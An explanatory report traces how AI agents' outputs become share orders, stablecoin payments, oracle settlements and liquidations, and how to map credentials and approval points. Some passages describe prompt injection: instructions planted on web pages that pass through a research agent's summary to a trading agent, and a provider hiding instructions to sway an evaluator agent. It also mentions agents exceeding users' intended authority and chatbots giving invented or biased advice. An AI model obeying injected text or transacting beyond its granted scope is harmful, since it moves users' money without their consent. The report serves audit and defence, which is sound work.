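# How AI Advice Becomes Blockchain and Financial Transactions Without Human Review, and How to Control It

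## How payments and trades are authorised, and where AI now enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. If one of those tools places orders with a broker or moves money out of an account, the model's output can become a financial transaction. Sometimes the transaction gets human review, meaning that a person examines it and can refuse it before it takes effect. Often the customer has instead given the agent delegated authority, which is advance permission to transact within stated limits, and nobody reviews the individual transaction.

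Software has sent orders to stock exchanges for decades, and the rules of a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) are the same for people and programs. AI agents mostly use these existing systems, and how much a mistake costs depends heavily on which one they use. To show why, the examples below follow $200 through a broker and then $200 through a blockchain, at first with no AI involved.

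### A $200 share order

Customers of the US broker Robinhood can now type an order such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to an agent (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Suppose a customer places that order by hand instead.

The authority for a trade comes from the customer's brokerage account. The customer accepted an agreement when opening the account and logs in with a password and usually a second check on a phone. The broker treats any order that arrives through that login as the customer's own. The broker also keeps the cash and the record of who owns which shares, so the customer never holds anything that could move the assets by itself.

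Next the broker runs pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They check whether the account holds $200, whether Ford is currently trading, and whether the size or price is so unusual that someone probably mistyped it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run such checks. None of them tests whether the customer really wanted to buy Ford.

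If an order passes, it goes to an exchange or to a trading firm that fills retail orders. At a busy time of day, it is filled in about a second. The trade is then binding, but the shares and cash change hands later. For US shares, this happens through a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller, and since May 2024 it has happened on the next business day.

A customer can cancel an order until it fills. After that, an exchange can cancel the trade if the price was clearly out of line with the market, but not because the customer regrets it or gave a foolish instruction that filled at a normal price. A broker can correct its own mistake at its own expense. The most important remedy is that the customer can sell the shares again. Someone who buys $200 of the wrong stock still owns about $200 of stock, so the loss is however much the price falls before they sell. Options, borrowed money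 or a thousand repeated orders can make the loss far larger.

### A $200 stablecoin transfer

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. USDC, issued by the company Circle, is the stablecoin that matters most for AI agents. To send it, a person needs a wallet, which is software or hardware that holds the keys used to sign blockchain transactions. A private key is a very long secret number, and the wallet's public address is derived from it. A signature is another number, computed from the key and the exact content of a transaction. Anyone can check the signature against the address without learning the key. The check fails if someone changes even one digit of the payee or the amount.

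USDC is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets according to its code. It stores a table of addresses and their balances. Sending $200 in USDC subtracts 200 from the sender's balance and adds 200 to the recipient's.

The wallet writes a message naming the payee's address and the amount, the holder of the key signs it, and the wallet sends it to the network. The network's computers check that the signature fits the address, that the sender can pay the network fee, and that nobody has already used this message. The contract checks that the balance covers the amount and that Circle has blocked neither address. These are the only checks. No bank officer or fraud department compares the payee's address with a name, so a mistaken payment still goes through if it is correctly signed and passes these checks.

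*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the key as a bearer asset, which, like cash, gives control to whoever has it. A broker can suspend a stolen login, but the owner of a stolen key can only try to move the money before the thief does. The survey contrasts a signed transaction with an ordinary web request, such as a weather query, where an error produces a wrong answer and the program can retry.

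Finality, the point after which the system that processed a transaction can no longer reverse it, comes quickly. On Base, the blockchain that the US crypto exchange Coinbase incubated and that carries much of the agent traffic, a transfer shows up within seconds. Some minutes later, it becomes as hard to undo as a transfer on Ethereum, the larger blockchain to which Base reports its transactions. After that, the payee can still choose to send the money back. Circle can freeze the USDC at an address, but a freeze does not return it to the sender. Someone who sends $200 to the wrong address has no asset to resell and in most cases loses the full amount.

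### How a model's output becomes an order or a payment

A language model only produces text, and tool calls connect that text to money. A program around the model gives it a list of tools, describing each tool and the inputs it requires. When the model produces text in the right format, such as the name of an order tool followed by "buy", Ford's ticker and 200 dollars, the program reads the text and runs the tool, and ordinary software handles everything after that.

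The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, lets an agent work with different brokers without a separate adapter for each. The broker runs a server that lists the available actions. The customer connects an agent to the server and logs in, and the agent's calls then carry the customer's authority. Robinhood opened such a connection to technically minded customers in May 2026, and Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase let their users connect agents in the same way.

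When an AI agent places the Ford order, the account agreement, pre-trade controls, fill and settlement stay the same. The only difference is that a model composed the order, and depending on the permission settings, the customer may never have seen it. The broker's checks cannot make up for this because they never tested whether the customer intended the trade.

To make transactions from a wallet, an agent's program must either hold the private key or call a service that signs for it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, cites OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model controls keys or has delegated signing authority. If neither the wallet nor the signing service imposes limits, the model's output is the final decision on the transaction.

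x402 is a protocol built for payments of this sort. Its name comes from a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", that lay almost unused for decades. Coinbase introduced the protocol in May 2025, and since July 2026 it has had a foundation under the Linux Foundation with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. A payment runs as follows:

1. The agent's software requests something from a web server: data, a computation, an answer from another model.
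2. The server returns code 402 with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that address. This happens off the blockchain.
4. The software repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that relays such payments, verifies the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The USDC contract moves the money and logs the transfer, and the server delivers.

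The wallet that pays and the party that submits the transaction are therefore different, which matters when counting these payments. The signature in step 3 authorises one payment of a fixed amount, but other kinds of signature can permit much more.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry for agents, distinguishes direct settlement from escrow. In direct settlement, the money goes immediately to the provider's wallet. In escrow, it goes to a shared smart contract, which transfers it to the provider later. Unlike direct settlement, escrow leaves time before that transfer when the contract could still return the money, if its code provides for refunds.

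### Four levels of autonomy

People call almost anything that involves a model "autonomous", so a scale is useful. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial work. The Ford examples are illustrations added in this report.

- **Level 0, advisory.** The agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action. It suggests Ford; the customer places the order.
- **Level 1, supervised.** The agent executes types of transaction that people approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A regular $200 purchase goes through, while one for $2,000 waits.
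- **Level 2, delegated.** The agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review periodically. It picks Ford from a permitted list, and the customer finds out from the monthly statement.
- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** People set goals and constraints only. The customer asked for growth with moderate risk, and the agent runs the portfolio.

"Supervised" is a somewhat misleading word for level 1, because no human reviews a routine purchase at that level; a person approved the category, perhaps months earlier. The scale has no clear place for the arrangement many people probably picture, in which the agent drafts each order and the customer confirms it. Mao and colleagues call such tools co-pilot systems and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent. Robinhood offers confirmation as an option, so two customers with the same product can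 give their agents very different degrees of autonomy. An auditor therefore has to classify each account by how its owner set it up.

The definition also leaves out the trading programs that have run in markets for decades, which Mao and colleagues call programmatic traders. Such a program follows fixed rules, such as buying 20 shares if the price falls below $10. Someone can read the rule, test it on old prices and know what it will do with a given input. A language model is much harder to inspect, test and predict. Algithami notes that its output can vary between runs on identical input, because the software samples from a range of possible continuations. It also takes in ordinary language, including news stories, web pages and messages from strangers. That lets it handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but it also allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where the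 AI will read it so that the AI treats the text as an instruction. A fixed-rule program can receive a false price, but that price can't change its rules.

In practice the two kinds mix. Robinhood's "Loops" let a customer have an agent check the market each morning and trade when certain conditions hold. This is close to a standing order with a model attached if the condition is a price, but if the condition is bad news for carmakers, the model must judge whether it has been met.

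### How much of this is happening

At the end of September 2026, Robinhood began offering agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. By then, more than 150,000 customers, about half of one percent, had opened agent accounts through the technical connection from May.

Robinhood's other figure is nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on its platform, as of late September. Roberts repeats it without saying what counts as a transaction. Across 150,000 accounts, that would average about 200 a day each, or one every two minutes of a normal trading session. A few very busy accounts could raise the average, but 200 completed trades a day is still hard to believe for the average retail customer. The figure makes more sense if it includes orders that agents sent and then changed or cancelled, or every request for a price or a balance. Until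 Robinhood defines the term, the figure is evidence of heavy machine traffic but a poor measure of how many shares agents bought.

The figures for x402 raise a similar problem, though anyone can examine the payments on public ledgers. The most frequently repeated number comes from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports from the firm's October study that Base had carried only about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025, and that the running total passed 138 million in the third quarter of 2026. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, puts the total at 138.5 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had fallen from 73 days to 18 minutes, and it interprets the payments as made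 by AI agents with their own budgets.

TRM Labs, a competitor, had reached a very different view a month earlier. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) starts with a larger dataset of 198.9 million settlements, worth $52.7 million, made on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. It then excludes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removes about half the money, leaving $25.62 million that looks like commerce.

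To find the agents in that remainder, Hodge applies two tests. The permissive test counts any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.62 million qualifies, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

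The firms' figures differ mostly because the firms measured different things. Chainalysis counted payments through x402, a protocol designed for agents. Its earlier tally broadly covered transactions by wallets interacting with x402, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that much of the early surge came from PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could mint by making small x402 payments. Hodge looked at who was paying and measured the payments in dollars. The unit matters a great deal because payments of a dollar or more made up 95% of the value in Chainalysis's earlier analysis, while tiny payments make up most of the count.

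A third count, by academic researchers, mostly supports the sceptics. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. This is so close to Chainalysis's total that Chainalysis probably removed little, although its period ran about three months longer. Ling and colleagues also found that in 21% of settlements a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop, and in another 64% the payer and payee belonged to the same cluster of linked wallets. Only 15% reached anyone outside the payer's cluster. Inflating the count is also very cheap, since facilitators pay the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million settlements, or a quarter of a cent each. Scripts that fund a wallet and immediately spend from it would produce Chainalysis's 18-minute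 median just as well as busy agents would.

None of these methods can detect an AI, because a scheduled script and a language model leave the same record on a blockchain. Hodge has to infer from behaviour which one is acting, and the inference is sometimes unreliable. Hodge concedes that an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price would look like a script. An agent that made only $200 transfers would fail even the permissive test because its average is too high, so the true figure could exceed 7.5%. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their linked clusters may be legitimate companies that fund many customers' agents from one treasury.

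Even so, any errors would have to be very large for the 138 million to be an accurate count of purchases by AI agents. Ling and colleagues traced $44.1 million but could follow only $187,861 of it to a service listed in x402's public catalogue. Hodge estimates that identifiable agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month through the protocol.

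## Tracing how AI output reaches a transaction

The people who run a system can find out which payments an AI made by inspecting the system's logins, keys, prompts and code, while anyone counting payments on a public ledger has to guess. Starting with the payment and working back is more reliable than starting with the model and following its output forward, which misses paths. For example, the output may go into a database that another team's software reads a week later, and the team that runs the model may not know the other software exists.

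### Mapping a system from its credentials

A credential is anything a bank, broker or blockchain accepts as authority, such as a password, a private key or an access token (a long code that lets a program into an account). The mapping takes seven steps.

1. List every credential that can move money. Include broker logins, access tokens for payment services, private keys, and any permission a wallet has given a smart contract to withdraw its tokens. Include the ones nobody is using.
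2. Add every credential that can change the conditions under which money moves, such as the key that sets a lending program's limits or the account that can replace a payroll program's code. People tend to leave these out because they can't transfer a cent by themselves.
3. For each credential, write down the most it could do: which assets, which payees, how much and for how long. Take this from the settings that the bank or contract enforces. The company's policy may be $500 a day while the token allows the whole balance.
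4. Find every person and program that can use the credential, then everything that can influence them: prompts, web pages, emails, price feeds, scores, settings files, messages from other agents. Do the same for each of those inputs, until the path reaches a person's decision or something that outsiders can change.
5. Mark each place where a model's output enters.
6. Follow each path forward again and mark the last point at which a person could have refused the specific transaction. If the last person on the path approved only a category, a policy or a piece of code, record what they approved and when.
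7. Test the map. Change one input in a test copy of the system and see whether the effects turn up where the map predicts.

When a customer's agent buys $200 of Ford stock, its credential is the access token the customer gave it, which may allow trades with everything in the account. The agent's inputs are the customer's request, the broker's tool descriptions and any news it reads, which comes from outsiders. If the customer has turned on confirmations, their last chance to refuse the trade is at the confirmation screen. Otherwise, it was when they set up the agent.

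Larger systems usually have several paths from a model to a transaction. Algithami sorts systems into five patterns by how the agent connects to a blockchain: read-only analysis, drafting and simulating transactions, delegated execution, signing with its own key, and workflows with several agents. This list is useful for checking what is connected to a wallet, but AI output can also move money when the AI has no wallet connection, because an oracle passes the output on or a programmer built it into code. The six routes below include those cases.

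### A person acts on a chatbot's advice

At this advisory level, the customer reviews each order by placing it, but how useful that review is depends on whether they check anything first.

Estimates of how many people take financial advice from AI vary widely. SoFi, a US company that sells investment accounts, surveyed 1,000 US adults for a report published in October. According to Action News Jax's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), three-quarters of the investors turned to AI with investing questions, and 86% of those who used it had made a decision based on what it produced. Gallup's numbers are much lower. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool, or about 14% of all adults. Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults in March and April, according to Georgia CEO's *More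 than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). Much of the gap arises because SoFi's percentages cover only people who invest, while Gallup's 18% is a share of everyone who sought financial guidance.

Surveys of investors elsewhere give figures in between. In Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey of 836 UK retail investors, 54% had used AI for investing information, but only 11% for ideas on what to buy. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) cites figures that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, use AI to choose or change investments.

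*AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports an HSBC survey in which 57% of affluent US investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% named it as the most influential factor in their latest decision. This is compatible with SoFi's 86% because that figure includes anyone who has ever based a decision on AI.

The surveys mostly record attitudes to checking AI output. In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 86% understood the need to check an AI's sources, but 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone, so at least 24% must have held both views. It also reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated.

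Experiments are better evidence because they record what people do. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment run in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, some of whom played advisers or banks. Investors first decided how much to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. For any given amount, one fund paid more whatever the index did, and a careful investor could work out which one from the fees. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The share was 87% when the researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to promote the better fund, and 34% when they instructed it to promote the worse one.

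The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, was able to identify the better fund and did so 99% of the time with a neutral prompt. Telling investors that it belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Human lay advisers working for a commission had less effect, with 80% and 49% choosing the better fund. The participants earned £4.46 on average, and people may well check more carefully when their savings are at stake. Still, most participants failed to catch bad advice even though they had the numbers they needed to do so.

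*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more resistance. In the study, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then each saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. Afterward, 81% changed their allocation. Of those, 95% moved toward the advice, going about half of the way. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. The recommendations came from two OpenAI models of spring 2024 that had received identical information, so how much risk people took depended partly on which model's advice they saw. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The advice may have had less influence than in the study by Greubel and colleagues partly because these participants saw a fixed table of numbers, while Greubel's could chat.

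Sometimes AI advice reaches the customer through a professional. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers of a large German savings bank, using a machine-learning model that recommended personal loans to invest in. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it, mainly because a human's involvement increased their emotional trust in the advice, not because they thought it was better. The advice was good on average, so they gained by following it more closely. If the advice were bad, the same trust would weaken their own review of it.

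Errors on this route reach everyone who asks a similar question. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found that stock recommendations from four chatbots contained outdated and invented information. The advice also depends on the prompt. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's advice was broadly in line with standard economic theory, but that the model recommended different equity allocations to men and women. Two-thirds of that difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts.

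Trades are hard to trace back to AI advice because the broker's record shows only that a customer logged in and bought Ford shares. The chatbot company stores the conversation, unless the customer has deleted it. A firm whose staff trade on AI advice can reconstruct the reasons for a trade only if it requires them to keep both the prompt and the answer.

### A person signs what an agent drafted

In this arrangement, the agent fills in the transaction, and a person presses "confirm" at the broker or signs in the wallet. This step is an approval gate, where a transaction waits until a person or an independent check accepts it.

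The screen for a share order shows the stock, the amount and the type of order, which is nearly everything that matters. Blockchain transactions are harder to read. The data to be signed consists of a contract's address, a code for one of the contract's functions, and the inputs to that function. If the wallet recognises the contract, it translates this data into words; otherwise it may show the raw data. The agent also describes the transaction in its chat window, perhaps as "swap $200 of USDC for ether", but it produces this description separately from the data, so the two can differ.

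An allowance is a common example. Before a trading contract can take USDC from a wallet, the owner has to sign an allowance, the maximum that the contract may withdraw. Many applications request an unlimited allowance so the user won't have to sign again next time, and an agent may copy the practice. A person who meant to spend $200 would then have let the contract withdraw all the USDC the wallet holds or later receives. Simulating the transaction may not reveal the problem, because signing an allowance doesn't change any balance.

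The signer can refuse, but can judge the transaction only by what the wallet shows, so the map should record what the signer sees. A bad draft usually damages one transaction, but it does more harm if it grants a lasting permission or if the signer approves a hundred drafts at once.

After someone signs a transaction that an AI drafted, the ledger contains only that person's ordinary signature, so they get the blame for any mistake unless the organisation kept the draft and can show where it came from. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the view of Chandler Fang, founder of the start-up T54 Labs, that the financial system can operate only by passing all liability back to a human. Fang is promoting an alternative, but his description is accurate for transactions that a person signs.

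### An agent acts under delegated authority

Delegated authority lets an agent make many transactions based on a single decision by a person. On a blockchain, the agent does not need the owner's private key, because a programmable wallet can accept a second key that works only within limits. One product for delegated transactions lets agents transact on more than 25 blockchains under user-defined rules, according to the OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*.

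When an agent runs on a schedule, the person is even less involved. A timer starts a program at the same time each trading day, and the program sends the model that day's data with a saved instruction, which may be months old. If the instruction is to buy $200 of Ford whenever the news about carmakers is good, and the agent misreads the news as good every day, it can spend about $4,200 before the customer sees a monthly statement.

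Ordinary software faults can also cause a double purchase. If the broker fills an order but its reply gets lost, the program may send the order again. To prevent this, the program has to attach a unique number to each order, and the broker has to reject repeats. Algithami notes that on a blockchain, other traders can see pending transactions and trade around them at the sender's expense, so an agent that always accepts a wide range of prices can lose a little on every run.

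Once the agent starts work, the user can no longer refuse a specific transaction, but can still revoke the agent's authority before the next one. Lichtenberg reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned firms about agents acting beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Step 3 of the mapping often shows that the actual and intended authority differ. For example, the user may have intended a limit of $200 a day, while the token allows anything.

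An agent's transactions are easy to trace if it has its own token or key, because each transaction identifies the agent. If it uses the owner's login, its orders look like the owner's. Some payment systems also record little on the public ledger. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, in which an agent can open a session by locking up money and then sign small vouchers off the blockchain as it uses a service. The ledger may show little more than the session's opening and closing, even if the agent made hundreds of purchases, and the details exist only in the buyer's and seller's records.

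### AI output feeds an oracle or settles a market

Smart contracts can't look up anything outside their blockchain, so they depend on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices. When an oracle posts data, the contracts that rely on it pay out or sell assets automatically. If an AI produces that data, it can therefore move the money of people who have never used the AI.

Delphi, a market that the company Gensyn launched in April 2026 according to FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, works this way. It is a kind of prediction market, in which people buy shares in possible answers to a question and the holders of the right answer get paid. Anyone can create a market. The creator writes the question, chooses an AI model as judge and publishes the prompt that the judge will receive. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, part of the documentation for Delphi's test version,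 describes two ways to settle:

- A cloud model, such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, looks up the sources itself. Nobody else can rerun it and be sure of an identical result.
- A "verifiable" model runs in a controlled environment. The creator looks up the data by hand and adds it to the prompt. The software then issues a receipt containing the model, the full prompt and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can repeat the computation and compare fingerprints.

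Gensyn acknowledges that the second method doesn't check whether the data entered into the model is correct. In its example, the creator of a market on whether oil will exceed $120 finds a price of $107 and enters it, and the model answers "No". If the creator had entered $127 by mistake, the model would have answered "Yes", and the receipt would have confirmed that answer too.

Nobody appears able to override the result after settlement. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that each market has its own contract, which cannot be upgraded, so the company can hide a market in its app but cannot rewrite it. The settlement documentation describes no appeal. The creator has 24 hours to settle the market. Under the rules in Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a creator who misses the deadline forfeits the money that opened the market, and the market then settles automatically. The creator is therefore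 the last person who can refuse to submit the AI's answer, and refusing means losing that money. The creator also keeps a position in the market, so they can have a financial stake in the figure they enter.

That arrangement falls short of a standard Gensyn itself proposed. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* calls an answer "credibly neutral" if it depends on the facts and never on who has bet what. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt comes close to this standard, unlike a creator who holds shares and enters the data.

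UMA, the oracle that Polymarket uses, leaves more room for people to intervene. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and anyone can dispute it by posting another. Holders of UMA's token then vote on the dispute, and a majority of the tokens decides. UMA has tested an AI agent that researches Polymarket questions alongside the human proposers without putting money at risk. UMA describes the aim as "AI proposes and humans decide". A newer version also gives administrators some control. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited part of it, lists restrictions on who may propose answers and who may settle, and a pause before proposals. But voting is a weak safeguard if a few people hold most of the votes. Gensyn, a competitor, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found nine wallets controlling nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes.

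Gensyn's remedy lets an AI give the first answer and makes that answer harder to overturn. Let ε be the probability that the AI is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker needs α of the votes to overturn a right answer, but only 1 − α to protect a wrong one. Gensyn defines vulnerability as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, which is smallest when α = 1 − ε. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. If bettors can influence the first answer, the vulnerability is at least 50% at any threshold.

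These percentages measure how easy an attack is, not how likely a theft is. They also don't reflect a drawback of the proposal. With a 95% threshold, people could hardly ever correct the AI, because anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can keep a wrong answer in place. The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't change ε by tampering with what the AI reads, a problem Gensyn leaves for later work.

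An error in the answer affects every contract that relies on it. The trace is unusually good because the ledger shows the answer and the payouts, and Delphi displays the prompt and the model's output. The record is weaker on where the data came from.

### AI-written code or settings later move money

A programmer asks a model to write a refund program. A colleague reads and approves the code, and a month later the program starts paying refunds. No model runs at that point, so an inventory of AI systems won't include the program, even though a model wrote it.

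The colleague reviewed the code, but nobody reviews individual refunds. Code review is a real check, but small errors get through. Suppose the program stores amounts in cents and the payment service expects dollars. The program sends a $200 refund as 20,000, and the service pays $20,000. Tests may not catch this if they use a simulated payment service that accepts any number. Settings files are riskier because people read them less carefully than code. One line may hold the address of the wallet that receives all of a company's customer payments, and an error there is hard to spot because a wrong address looks much like the right one.

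Once approved, such code is as predictable as any other fixed-rule program, so the same mistake affects every payment. A tester who tries a realistic case will reliably find it. Whoever approves the release is the last person who can refuse. If nobody can upgrade a smart contract, the chance to refuse ends permanently when the contract goes live.

The payment log records the program's account, and the code's version history records the programmer who submitted each change. Neither necessarily shows whether AI was used. To connect the two records, an investigator needs to know which version of the code was running at the time of the payment, so the payment log should include the version number.

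### One agent's output instructs another

Companies often divide work between agents. A research agent reads the web and writes summaries, and a trading agent with access to the account acts on them. Even if the research agent has no credentials, a prompt injection on a web page can carry over into its summary and reach the trading agent, which is designed to rely on those summaries. The map should therefore treat the summary as an input and trace it back to the web pages behind it.

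Agents also pay one another. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the platform Virtuals, in which two agents agree on terms, and a contract holds the payment in escrow. An "evaluator agent" then judges the finished work, and the contract releases or returns the money based on that judgment. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, also gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The evaluator's opinion on whether a report is good enough may look like quality control, but it decides the payment. Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator creates a new way to attack the system. A provider could try to compromise the evaluator by hiding instructions in the work it delivers.

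Having no evaluator can be worse. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for payments that agents on Virtuals made to each other without escrow or verification.

Any human review happens before the agents start exchanging messages, when someone connects them or sets a budget. Errors can seem more credible as agents pass them on. For example, a summary may present a rumour from a web page as a finding, which then becomes the stated reason for an order. Each agent's log shows a normal request and a normal response, and if the agents belong to different companies, neither company can see the whole chain. If every message in the chain carries the same reference number, someone can join the logs later.

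### From a false news item to a forced sale

A hypothetical lending program on a blockchain lets people borrow USDC against a token they deposit as collateral. It has a setting called the liquidation threshold, initially 80%. If a borrower's debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, anyone may repay half of the debt and take collateral worth 5% more than the repayment. Traders run bots that look for such loans, and the repayments protect the lenders if the token's price falls.

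One borrower has deposited $10,000 of the token and owes $7,500. The limit is 80% of the deposit, or $8,000, so the loan is safe. Then a website falsely reports that the company behind the token is insolvent. A language model reads the news every hour and rates the token's risk from 0 to 100, and its rating rises from 35 to 78. The lending program's managers have a script that lowers the limit to 70% of the deposit when the rating passes 70. The script signs the change with the managers' key.

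The borrower's limit is now $7,000, so their $7,500 debt is over the limit even though the token's price hasn't moved and they have done nothing. A bot repays $3,750 of the debt and takes $3,937.50 worth of the token. The borrower loses $187.50 and keeps about 61% of their tokens, so they also gain less if the price later rises.

The damage then spreads to borrowers who were still within their limits after the change. The bots sell the tokens they took, and the price falls by 6%. A second borrower deposited $10,000 of the token and owes $6,700, which was within the new limit of $7,000. Their collateral is now worth $9,400 and their limit is $6,580, so a bot takes part of their collateral too. At the old threshold, their limit would have been $7,520.

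| Event | Who or what caused it | What the record shows | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report appears | An outsider | A news article | Nobody at the lending program |
| Rating rises to 78 | The language model | A new number in a database | Nobody, unless someone checks ratings before use |
| Threshold falls to 70% | A script with the managers' key | A routine change of settings | The managers, if changes wait for approval |
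| First borrower loses collateral | A trader's bot | An ordinary liquidation | The borrower, by repaying in time |
| Price falls 6% | Bots selling tokens | Ordinary sales | Nobody |
| Second borrower loses collateral | A trader's bot | An ordinary liquidation after a price fall | The borrower, by repaying in time |

The model only produced a number. The script used a key that can't transfer tokens, and it only changed a percentage. The bots that took the collateral have no connection to the AI and followed the lending program's public rules. An auditor looking for transactions made by AI would find none, and one who investigated only the second borrower's loss would probably blame the market.

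Someone who starts only from credentials that can transfer the collateral would find the lending contract and could easily stop there. The managers' key is on the list only because step 2 includes credentials that can change the conditions. Tracing back from that key leads to the script, then to the rating, and then to a website that anyone might have written. If the script signs immediately, the last human decision on that path was approving the rule that a rating above 70 lowers the threshold, perhaps months before the article appeared.

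## Cases in which automated decisions lost money

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a program that contained no AI. The program had authority to trade, repeated one mistake for about 45 minutes, and had no limit that could stop it. Missing limits also explain much of what has gone wrong with language models since 2024. It helps to compare such cases by what the system decided, what authority it held, which limit was missing, how long people took to notice, and how much of the money was recovered.

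### Knight Capital, 2012

The best account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The program was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It handled roughly 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

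SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop trading once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician had to install the code on eight servers but missed one, and nobody checked the work.

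When the first orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. SMARS turned 212 small orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

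Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or about $2.2 million for each of the 212 customer orders. The per-minute average is only a rough guide to what Knight would have saved by stopping a minute sooner, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which it closed its positions.

SMARS, Knight's order router, could send orders straight to the exchanges. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but didn't compare them with the orders SMARS sent out, a comparison that would have revealed the problem at once. Another control kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't cover these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight had also set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but no software enforced it, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion.

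From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the first bad trade, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, fell behind in heavy trading and couldn't block orders.

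People noticed fairly quickly that something was wrong but still needed about 45 minutes to stop it. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started Power Peg too.

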